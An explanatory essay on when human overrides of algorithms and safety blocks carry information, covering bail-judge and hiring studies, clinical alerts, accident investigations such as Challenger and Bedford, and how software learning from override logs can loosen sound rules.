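Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked what would have happened if bail judges had always followed an algorithm's recommendations. The judges, in a large mid-Atlantic American city, decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

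An algorithm scores each defendant's risk from facts such as age and earlier arrests. It recommends detaining the riskiest 16 percent and releasing everyone else. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

Some overrides reflect a judge's preferences rather than the judge's knowledge. For example, a strict judge may agree with the algorithm about who is most dangerous but want to detain more people. Only overrides that come from disagreement about who is dangerous can show whether the judge predicts better than the algorithm.

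Suppose an algorithm sorts 100 defendants into five groups of 20, whose chances of misconduct are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent. If it releases the safest 80, the expected number of misconduct cases is 10, a rate of 12.5 percent. A strict judge releases only 60 people, and 11 percent of them commit misconduct. The judge's rate is lower only because the judge released fewer people. The algorithm's safest 60 would have had a rate of 10 percent, so the judge was worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct.

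Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in strictness will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any gap comes from choosing different people to release. The comparison separates skill from preference, just as *d′* separates a detector's sensitivity from its threshold.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

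The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judges detained. Nobody knows whether those defendants would have missed court or committed new crimes if released, because they were in jail. Depending on whether the researchers assume the best or the worst about all of them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

They got a more useful answer from the way the court assigns cases. About 60 judges rotate through shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets among those arrested at the same time and place, and every judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk of the whole group, including those whom other judges would have detained.

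Many judges release almost everybody. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. From this they estimated that the average misconduct risk of all defendants was 14.7 percent.

They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each of several risk scores. For example, the average risk was 13.8 percent among the roughly 80 percent of defendants whom the algorithm would release. Joining these estimates gave a line showing the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had at any release rate from about 70 to 100 percent. Finally, they compared each judge with this line, allowing for the possibility that a judge with few cases may look good or bad by luck.

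### Nine judges in ten

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 69 percent would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The comparison with the algorithm is fairly secure. The 90 percent estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, and a method that relies less on extrapolation still gives at least 87 percent. The result also barely changes if serious crimes are weighted more heavily than missed court dates, so the judges were probably not accepting more missed dates to prevent violence.

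The comparison with chance is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Releasing defendants at random would give a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent at any release rate, while the rate among those the judges released was 15.9 percent. If both figures are right, the 17 percent of defendants who stayed in jail had a risk of only about 9 percent, lower than that of the people released. But if the average risk of all defendants were 16 percent, a little over one standard error higher, the two groups would have been about equally risky.

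The researchers point out that releasing everybody would have produced a lower misconduct rate among those released than the judges' decisions did. But total misconduct would have risen from 13.2 to about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Skill seems to explain this better than luck, since judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second. Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in cases that looked similar on paper. A court would therefore learn almost nothing about its judges' skill from their override rates.

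To test whether judges used private information, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the same facts the original algorithm used. If a judge relied only on those facts, this imitation should do about as well as the judge. The better judges clearly outperformed it, so they were probably using other information. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that the extra information misled them.

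Much of that information was in writing. The judges usually decided from a report before the hearing, and hearings typically took less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or an officer's note that the defendant threatened a witness. In a survey, better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had committed a serious violent offense while on release.

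Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the top 10 percent reliably, so the "high-skill" group includes any judge with more than a 10 percent estimated chance of at least matching the algorithm. The group therefore probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm.

The study also can't show how the judges would have done without the algorithm, because they saw its advice before deciding. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. For instance, a judge might expect less blame for a release that the algorithm had recommended,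 and might then follow the advice without believing it.

### Hiring against the test

Employers face a similar choice when they give managers a test score for each applicant but let them hire whom they like. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of routine service job. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the best. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

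The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent much of that time in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25 percent.

A manager made an *exception* by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Hoffman and colleagues counted every such pair of applicants and divided the total by the largest number the manager could have made. If two green and two yellow people apply for two jobs, hiring both yellows creates four exceptions, the maximum. Hiring one of each color creates one, so the exception rate is 25 percent. This adjusts for the number of vacancies and the quality of the applicants, so a manager doesn't appear to make more exceptions merely because few green applicants applied. The average exception rate was 22 percent.

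Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even compared with those hired by other managers at the same location. Their workers should have stayed longer if managers made exceptions only when an interview had revealed something valuable. In the firms that recorded output per hour, more exceptions did not go with higher productivity, which is evidence against the possibility that managers were giving up length of stay for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that bias or mistaken judgment was behind at least some of the exceptions.

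Their data record hires but not job offers, which is a serious gap. A manager who offers a job to every green applicant, is turned down by all of them and then hires a yellow one appears to have overruled the test. Unattractive jobs could lead to many refusals and also lose workers quickly, so exceptions would be associated with short stays even if the managers' judgment was perfect. Comparing managers at the same location reduces this problem but does not remove it.

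The pattern across managers also doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who makes many bad exceptions may make some good ones too, and a ban would prevent both.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a different kind of natural experiment, created by a software fault. It examined a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The fault sometimes caused staff to see a wrong score. The researchers could work out the score the software should have shown, so they could check whether staff treated right and wrong scores differently.

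Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the terms used for blocks, *c* was higher than *m*, so an override was evidence that the score was wrong.

This is encouraging, but noticing a malfunction is easier than improving on software that works. Staff could look at a family's records themselves, so they may have caught the errors using facts the software was supposed to use. The corrected score is only an estimate of the risk to a child, so a low override rate for correct scores doesn't prove that following them was right.

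### Accurate operators and informative ones

An operator can make many mistakes and still have information that the rule lacks. Suppose a rule issues 1,000 blocks in cases that look identical to the software, and 900 of them are false. A doctor overrides half of the false blocks and a quarter of the valid ones. The doctor makes the right decision in 525 cases, whereas switching the rule off would give the right result in 900. But the doctor's likelihood ratio, *c*/*m*, is 2, so an override raises the odds that a block was false from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. The doctor's decisions are informative despite their low accuracy, because they reflect differences between the cases that the software could not detect.

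*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpertTest, a way to detect whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. The test pairs cases that are identical, or nearly so, on every fact the algorithm uses. For example, a doctor might admit one of two patients with the same test results and send the other home. If the doctor considered only those results, the decisions could just as well have been reversed, so swapping them should do no harm on average. If swaps usually turn right decisions into wrong ones, the doctor must have been using something else.

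The test tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, then counts the mistakes across all the pairs. It does this 1,000 times, with new coin tosses each time, and compares the real decisions with the shuffled ones. If the real decisions contain fewer mistakes than nearly all the shuffled sets, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Doctors decide whether to admit such patients with help from the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to the hospital within that time.

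| | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | High-risk patients admitted | Low-risk patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Alur and colleagues consider the score arguably more accurate than the doctors. Admitting patients who score above 1 is more accurate, but most of the difference is probably due to the doctors' greater caution. If the score were used to admit patients at the doctors' rate of 86 percent, by applying the lowest cutoff to some patients and the second lowest to the rest, it would be right about 55 percent of the time, the same as the doctors. The cutoff that produces the most correct decisions would send home 27 percent of the patients who turned out to be in danger, which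 few hospitals would accept.

ExpertTest found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions reflected useful information missing from the score. Across 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the decisions within a pair usually left the number of mistakes unchanged, because the doctor had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. But 42 swaps would have added mistakes, and only 2 would have removed any. One possible explanation is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out.

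The test shows that the doctors had extra information, but it doesn't show that they had much. Shuffling the 1,000 pairs would add an average of about 40 mistakes among 2,000 patients, so the information improved accuracy by about two percentage points.

Admission may also affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose a doctor admits one of two identical patients at random, and a specialist then treats bleeding that would have stopped by itself. The other patient recovers at home. The admission looks correct, and admitting the other patient instead would look like a mistake, though the doctor had no extra information. Alur and colleagues argue that the risk is small because a different doctor decides on the treatment and the records show who came back. Those safeguards help, but they would miss a patient who recovered at home from bleeding that a specialist would have treated.

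### From advice to safety blocks

The bail method needs a way to rank cases, which many safety rules lack. A risk score ranks every defendant, so the researchers could work out whom the algorithm would release at any release rate. A drug alert is often either shown or not, with no ranking. If a doctor overrides half of the alerts, researchers can't tell which half the rule would have dropped first. Rules that produce a score, as many fraud detectors do, are better suited to this comparison.

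Comparing outcomes also requires a goal that everyone accepts. The law gives bail judges one, and employers in the hiring study cared a lot about how long people stayed. A doctor who overrides an alert may be weighing bleeding against infection, pain or the patient's own wishes. If researchers count only the bleeding, a doctor who made a sensible trade-off will look careless.

High override rates make it easier to estimate the harm that canceled prescriptions would have caused. When a doctor heeds an alert, nobody sees what the drug would have done, just as nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. But many doctors override nearly every alert, and their patients' outcomes can help fill this gap, as the outcomes of defendants can when their judges release nearly everyone. If a hospital assigned patients to doctors by rota, researchers could use the injury rate among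 those doctors' patients to estimate roughly how dangerous the prescriptions canceled by more obedient doctors were.

The greatest obstacle is that serious harm is rare. Misconduct followed about 16 percent of releases, so a few hundred cases could be enough to learn something about a judge. Suppose instead that one overridden alert in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, and that a hard stop would halve that rate. A trial would need roughly 47,000 alerts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, whereas the Philadelphia trial had 342 alerts in all.

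## Accident investigations and the normalization of deviance

Some kinds of harm are too rare to show up in a trial, but when one occurs, investigators may spend a year or more on the case. They can review cockpit recordings, technical files and meeting minutes, and they often find that people had bypassed the same safeguard many times before without harm. Their reports are among the best evidence of how a group comes to treat departing from the rules as normal.

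### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had burned through it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how NASA, the US space agency, came to accept the damage.

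Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* includes her description of the early steps. When the damage first appeared, engineers ran tests and thought they had found the cause, and the next launch went well. The damage returned a few launches later, but a second O-ring kept the gas in. NASA accepted flying with slight erosion by waiving the O-ring requirements instead of stopping the program to redesign the joint. Engineers began work on the problem without much urgency because even the worst erosion had not caused a failure.

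Each time, NASA formally acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk before the next launch. But each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original requirement. The limit on acceptable damage rose a little at a time, and NASA did not notice how far it had moved.

According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, Vaughan found that nobody broke a rule or knowingly gambled with lives. The waivers were part of NASA's own procedures. The better-known explanation is that managers in a hurry to launch knowingly overrode engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, but haste on the night before the launch cannot explain a process that Vaughan traces back to 1981.

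The engineers objected to the launch because of the cold weather. But they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. After years of accepted damage, the engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous, whereas a strict reading of the original requirement would have made those who wanted to launch prove that it was safe. The objections also show that the damage had not become normal to everyone, so Vaughan's account explains the years of waivers better than it explains the final decision.

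Knowing about the normalization of deviance may not protect an organization from it. In a later preface, Vaughan describes a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, seven years after her book first appeared.

### What a clean record proves

Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before Challenger's last flight. To see how little that proves, suppose every override has the same chance *p* of causing harm. The chance that *n* overrides in a row do no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would have only a 5 percent chance:

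(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the solution is close to

*p* = 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. After 300 overrides without harm, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent per override. After 24 shuttle missions without a loss, the risk of losing a shuttle could still have been about 12 percent per flight.

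If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as the burden of complying, overriding is worthwhile only if the risk is below one in 10,000, and showing that the risk is that low takes about 30,000 overrides without harm. A group running ten times that risk, or one in 1,000, would still have a 74 percent chance of getting through 300 overrides without harm, so most such groups would have a clean record and would be wrong to trust it.

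A record of mostly false blocks is even weaker evidence about the risk of overriding valid ones. If 5 percent of the overridden blocks were valid, 300 overrides would include only about 15 valid blocks, and the chance of harm from overriding a valid block could be as high as 18 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same and that somebody would notice the harm, and neither assumption is safe when a practice is drifting. Challenger's last launch was much colder than any before it, so the earlier flights, already a poor guide to the average risk, were an even worse guide to the risk that morning.

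### Skipped checks at Bedford

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, while trying to take off, and all seven people on board died. The crew had left the gust lock on, which stops the wind from moving the control surfaces of a parked aircraft. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, explains that a routine check of the flight controls would have alerted the pilots to the lock, but that they had failed to do a complete check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

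A recorder on the aircraft held data from nine months of flights by the same two pilots, covering 176 takeoffs including the last attempt. The NTSB found complete checks before 2 of them and partial checks before 16. According to a list in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015), the pilots did at least part of the check before 7 of the first 10 takeoffs and 12 of the first 50, but only 6 of the remaining 126.

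Skipping a check does not override a block, but the aircraft also had a mechanical block. With the gust lock on, an interlock should have kept the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees. Tests on nine other G-IVs found that the levers could move three to four times as far. When the captain felt the levers stop short, he engaged the automatic throttle, which pushed them a little further. He overrode a valid block, but the NTSB thinks he probably did not understand what was holding the levers back.

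The captain then found that the controls would not move and called out that the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had rejected the takeoff within about 11 seconds, but they acted too late. The NTSB blamed the crew, the manufacturer for the faulty interlock, and the FAA for missing the fault when it certified the aircraft. The NTSB believes an interlock that worked as intended would most likely have prevented the accident.

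The NTSB suggests that pilots who repeat a check for years and never see it catch anything may come to think it is unimportant. Airline pilots often fly with new colleagues, which makes private habits harder to keep up, but these two almost always flew together. One was the chief pilot, whose job included making sure crews followed procedures. The company had threatened to dismiss pilots who willfully disregarded the rules, but it did not monitor flight data, and its latest safety audit had not included watching a flight. Because both pilots died, the NTSB had little direct evidence of their motives.

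The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association to examine flight data from other operators to find out how common such omissions were. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews failed to complete the check on 17.7 percent of flights, including 2.0 percent on which they did no valid check at all. The Bedford crew was far from typical, since they did no check before 90 percent of their takeoffs.

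The survey does not break its figures down by aircraft, though, so the average could hide other crews like them. The aircraft made about 379 flights each, so eight aircraft whose crews never did the check could account for all the flights without a check. The survey may also make business aviation look more careful than it is, because only about 1 percent of operators monitored flight data at the time.

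Crews' checking habits changed little after the accident. The share of flights with no check fell from 2.8 percent before it to about 1.5 percent afterwards, but had risen to 2.0 percent by the end of 2015. The overall share with an incomplete check was 17.7 percent before the NTSB's final report and 17.6 percent in the three months after it.

### An altitude warning at Guam

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 crashed while approaching Guam in bad weather, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's radar system had a minimum safe altitude warning for controllers. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a document from the investigation, records that the warning was off in nearly all of the island's airspace because of an intentional change to eliminate "numerous nuisance low altitude alerts."

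Settings prepared in March 1993 left the warning active only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered less than 4 percent of the area within 55 miles and did not include the approach to the runway. The staff had a problem with false alerts, but their solution also removed valid ones. The change left no entry in an override log. A controller who didn't know about it could easily have taken the silence to mean that every aircraft was high enough.

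The FAA's inhibition of the warning contributed to the crash but was not the main cause. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the NTSB found that the captain briefed and flew the approach badly and that the other two crew members failed to monitor him. FlightGlobal reported investigators' view that a working warning could have helped prevent the accident, but described the fault as a software error. People had disabled the warning on purpose, but to outsiders it looked like a malfunction.

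### The 2025 collision in Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that a conflict alert went off in the control tower about 26 seconds before the collision. Controllers there described such alerts as "pretty common", and there had been five in the last 18 minutes. The controller may have learned to ignore them, but their frequency alone does not show this.

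In the collision between PAT25 and Flight 5342, the controller responded about 6 seconds after the alert began, once he had finished an exchange with another helicopter. He did not override the alert. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, calls desensitization "a concern", but the controller's response time is weak evidence of it here. The NTSB recommends alerts that show how serious a conflict is, because the controller had to work that out from other information.

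The NTSB, citing Vaughan, did find normalization of deviance in a different practice, which kept traffic moving by letting helicopter pilots take responsibility for avoiding an airliner once they had seen it. An Army instructor admitted sometimes answering the controller before seeing a distant aircraft. Two months before the collision, FAA inspectors noted that a controller had told arriving aircraft that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopters had reported this. A tower manager said controllers would "just make it work".

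The claim that nothing had gone wrong was true only if near misses were ignored. Radar data from 2018 to 2025 included 348 encounters in which helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airplanes, an average of 5.6 a month. By the rule of three, about 350 encounters without a collision are consistent with a risk of up to almost 1 percent per encounter. At that rate, there would be roughly one collision every two years in Washington.

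Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but they prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. After a near miss in 2013 in the same area as the later collision, a group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt the proposal. O-ring damage was a similar warning, and NASA treated each flight that survived it as a reason to accept more damage.

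### Drift and learning

A group that relaxes a rule after many uneventful overrides may have learned that the rule was too strict. To its members, this can feel the same as drift. Good records do not distinguish the two either, since NASA documented its decisions at every stage and still drifted.

Learning requires a fixed standard of comparison. If each review accepts damage 20 percent worse than the last one did, after ten reviews the group will be accepting about six times the original amount, although nobody proposed a sixfold increase. If every review also had to justify the total change since the beginning, the group would at least know how large a departure it was approving.

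Learning also requires evidence of how often the danger arises, not only of harm. Pilots who doubted the control check could have done it before every flight and counted how often they found the gust lock on. If they had found it off in all 175 checks, they could have used the rule of three to estimate that the chance of leaving it on was at most 1.7 percent. The Bedford crew's 175 earlier takeoffs support the same estimate, because the controls moved normally each time, but the crew risked everyone on board to get that evidence.

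A change based on learning should also be limited to the cases the evidence covers. If most of Guam's false alerts came from a few places or flight paths, for example, the staff might have adjusted the warning there and left it unchanged elsewhere. The reason for the change matters too. Someone can test the claim that "this alert goes off for aircraft that are safely above the ground," but "we always ignore it and nothing happens" would be just as true of a valid warning about a rare danger.

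### The medicine cabinet in Nashville

On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, needed the sedative Versed before a scan. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, typed "VE" into a computerized medicine cabinet, which did not dispense Versed. She used the cabinet's override function and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) describes signs she missed, including that vecuronium is a powder while Versed is a liquid. Vaught injected the vecuronium and left Murphey to be scanned. By the time anyone discovered the mistake, Murphey was brain-dead.

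Nurses at the hospital used the override every day. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, reports that nurses had used it to obtain almost two dozen medicines for Murphey in the days before her death. By the rule of three, that record provides about as little evidence of safety as NASA's 24 missions.

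Nurses testified that they could use overrides to bypass delays while the hospital upgraded its technology, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death*. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the error. If so, the habit of overriding had outlasted its cause, as Reason says situational violations often do. A federal inspection report, reproduced in ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, records that the pharmacy verified the Versed order at 2:49 p.m. and that Vaught took the vecuronium at 2:59. The right drug was therefore probably available under its generic name, midazolam, without an override.

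In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect but acquitted her of reckless homicide. She received three years' probation and had already lost her nursing license. Loller reports in *Former nurse guilty of homicide in medication error death* that her lawyer had argued she was not acting outside the norm. Even the state health department thought the hospital "carried a heavy burden of responsibility", according to WPLN News' *Ex-Vanderbilt nurse found guilty of a lesser charge in patient death case*.

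ISMP defends Vaught on the principles of *just culture*, which judges conduct by what the person understood at the time, not by how much harm followed. Under this approach, managers should support someone who makes a *human error*, such as picking up the wrong vial. They should coach someone who engages in *at-risk behavior*, a choice whose danger the person does not see or wrongly thinks justified. They should punish only *reckless behavior*, the conscious disregard of a serious and unjustifiable risk. ISMP argues that Vaught made an error and several at-risk choices but was not reckless, because she saw no great danger in an override her colleagues used daily.

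The jury's acquittal of Vaught on the recklessness charge is consistent with this. But criminal negligence requires only that a person should have noticed the risk. ISMP's argument is therefore a strong answer to the recklessness charge but a weaker one to the negligence charge, on which the jury convicted her. Vaught told the state nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted".

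ISMP also warns that prosecutions will discourage people from reporting mistakes. Vaught reported hers at once, and prosecutors used her admissions against her. Kentucky has since passed a law giving health workers immunity for mistakes on the job. The warning is plausible, but ISMP offers no measurement of how reporting changed.

### The substitution test

Investigators who want to separate a person's fault from the system's can ask whether a competent peer with the same training, information and pressures would have done the same. If the answer to this *substitution test* is yes, punishing or replacing the person is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

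The test works best on one act at a time. Vaught's decision to use the override passes easily, but her failure to read the name of the drug is a harder case. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* explains that she turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions on the back but never read the front. ISMP had received reports of people elsewhere who searched for Versed with the same two letters and took out vecuronium, but those reports do not show how many people would have noticed the mistake in time. A hospital could find out more by giving other nurses the same task in a simulation.

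The result can depend on which peers are used for comparison. The Bedford pilots fail when compared with the crews in the NBAA survey, who did at least a partial check on nearly all flights. NASA's managers might pass if they were compared with other NASA managers. When a whole group has normalized a deviation, every member will pass when compared with the others. Passing is then a reason not to single out the individual, but it is not evidence that the practice is safe. If competent people in another hospital or company would have acted differently, the local norm is probably the cause.

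The remedy may not depend on who was to blame. PSQH reports that Vanderbilt had no specific barrier to removing a paralyzing drug by override. At least one manufacturer has since let hospitals require five letters instead of two for an override search, which would protect both careless nurses and careful but unlucky ones.

### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports come from cases that ended badly, but many of the same departures from procedure occur without an accident. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49 percent of which involved at least one intentional departure. Even if such departures were harmless, investigators would find one in about half of all crashes. To show that a particular departure raises the risk, they need either its frequency on flights that land safely or a clear account of how it caused the accident. They had such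 an account at Bedford, because the skipped check would have revealed the lock.

Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. ISMP points out that Vaught would not have faced criminal charges for the same conduct if the patient had survived. It also notes that people involved in a fatal error replay it and cannot understand how they missed what now seems obvious. Their later self-criticism is therefore weak evidence of what they noticed at the time.

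Vaughan tries to avoid one kind of hindsight by reconstructing why each decision made sense to the people who made it. But her account still begins with the loss of a shuttle. A researcher who studied a successful program would probably also find problems that people had gradually come to accept, and only a comparison of failed and successful programs could show how often such acceptance leads to disaster. The same difficulty applies to Washington. The NTSB notes that there is no standard measure of when aircraft are "too close", which makes it hard to compare the risk at different airports. It has asked the FAA to define one and to publish a database of close encounters, including those that end safely.

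## How software that learns from overrides can loosen a sound rule

Software that learns from its own override log can loosen a rule within days, without anyone proposing the change. By comparison, NASA took years to drift, and the staff on Guam rewrote their altitude warning by hand. *Constraint erosion* is the loosening of a sound rule by a process that treats overrides as proof that the rule is wrong.

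### From a click to a looser rule

The software logs each override and labels the block as wrong, though an override alone doesn't show that. It then adjusts the rule to avoid such blocks, usually by requiring stronger signs of danger, and so interrupts people less often. These adjustments would be reasonable if the labels were correct.

Suppose a coding agent sorts 1,000 risky commands into five bands of 200, from least to most dangerous, and stops asking for approval in any band where users approve at least 90 percent of the commands. For users like Anthropic's testers, the earlier estimates are 0.864 for *m* and 0.97 for *c*. For users like the doctors in the Seoul emergency department, they are 0.54 and 0.96.

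| Band | Share of blocks that are valid | Override rate, users like the testers | Override rate, users like the Seoul doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 40% | 92.8% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 70% | 89.6% | 66.6% |

With users like the testers, the software would stop asking about the first four bands, which contain 132 of the 272 dangerous commands. With users like the Seoul doctors, it would stop asking about only the first two bands, which contain 12 dangerous commands. The testers would override 86.4 percent of blocks from a rule that is always right and 97 percent from one that is always wrong, so their override rate would exceed the 90 percent mark for any rule with fewer than about 66 percent valid blocks.

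Dropping the prompts does less immediate damage than it appears from these figures. Users like the testers would have refused only about 18 of the 132 dangerous commands, so about 18 more get through.

Careful operators can lose more useful warnings. A doctor who never makes a mistake might find that only one QT alert in ten is valid, because nine patients in ten already have an ECG arranged. The doctor overrides nine alerts and heeds the tenth. At an override rate of 90 percent, the software drops the alert, and the doctor loses 100 useful warnings in every 1,000 alerts. Every override was correct, but was based on information the software did not have.

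### A rule that no longer fires

Once the software stops prompting users about a band, they have nothing to refuse, and the log gains no new evidence about that band. If the agent later started working on a company's live servers, where the same commands could do far more harm, the software would have no refusals to learn from. Mistakes that loosen the rule therefore tend to last longer than mistakes that tighten it, because a rule that prompts users too often keeps producing approvals that can correct it.

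Chance makes this worse. Suppose users would approve 80 percent of a rule's prompts in the long run, short of the 90 percent mark. A batch of 20 prompts will contain at least 18 approvals about 21 percent of the time. If the software checks after every batch and never resumes asking once it stops, it has about a 90 percent chance of dropping the rule within 200 prompts.

### Hospital software that hides alerts

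Hospitals have already tried this kind of learning. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes SmartCDS, which hides reminders about the shingles vaccine at NYU Langone Health in New York. NYU Langone had 13 active pop-up alerts in 2012 and 107 in 2018, and clinicians ordered the vaccine after only about 5 percent of the shingles reminders.

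SmartCDS predicts whether a clinician will respond to a reminder, using facts about the patient and the clinician's past responses. It is trained on whether the clinician responded to the alert or ordered the vaccine. It retrains every day and hides the reminders that score in the bottom half. In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 lowest-scoring reminders.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders, so they turned the software on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It hid 44 percent of reminders, and clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with it on and 331 with it off. With only three weeks of each, the pilot could easily have missed a 5 or 10 percent fall in orders.

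Steady vaccine orders suggest that the software mostly hid reminders that clinicians would have ignored, but they do not show that the patients did not need the vaccine. Individual clinicians responded to anywhere from 0 to 92 percent of their reminders, and a model trained on their records will hide the most from those who respond least. The hospital then cannot find out whether better wording or training the clinicians would have changed their minds. Vaccine reminders are a fairly safe place to test such software, since a patient who misses the vaccine at one visit can get it at a later one.

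The risk is greater with drug alerts. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) trained models on 6,453 prescriptions that had set off alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The best model had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen rejected one 94% of the time. They propose that the hospital hide or soften the alerts a doctor will probably reject and email each doctor a weekly report of all of them. The email could reveal a mistake, but the patient may have been taking the drug for days by then.

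The model uses the doctor's identity as an input, so two patients with the same illness and the same prescription could get different protection because one doctor habitually rejects alerts. Three of the same researchers reviewed overrides at a Taipei hospital and judged nearly all of them inappropriate. If they were even roughly right, a model trained on such overrides would mostly learn to hide valid alerts.

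*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, finds only single-site studies showing that hospitals can suppress alerts by learning from each prescriber's responses, and nobody has shown that the method works more widely.

### Why a longer log does not help

Software cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make just by collecting more data about what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this even for an observer who knows exactly how a person would act in every situation.

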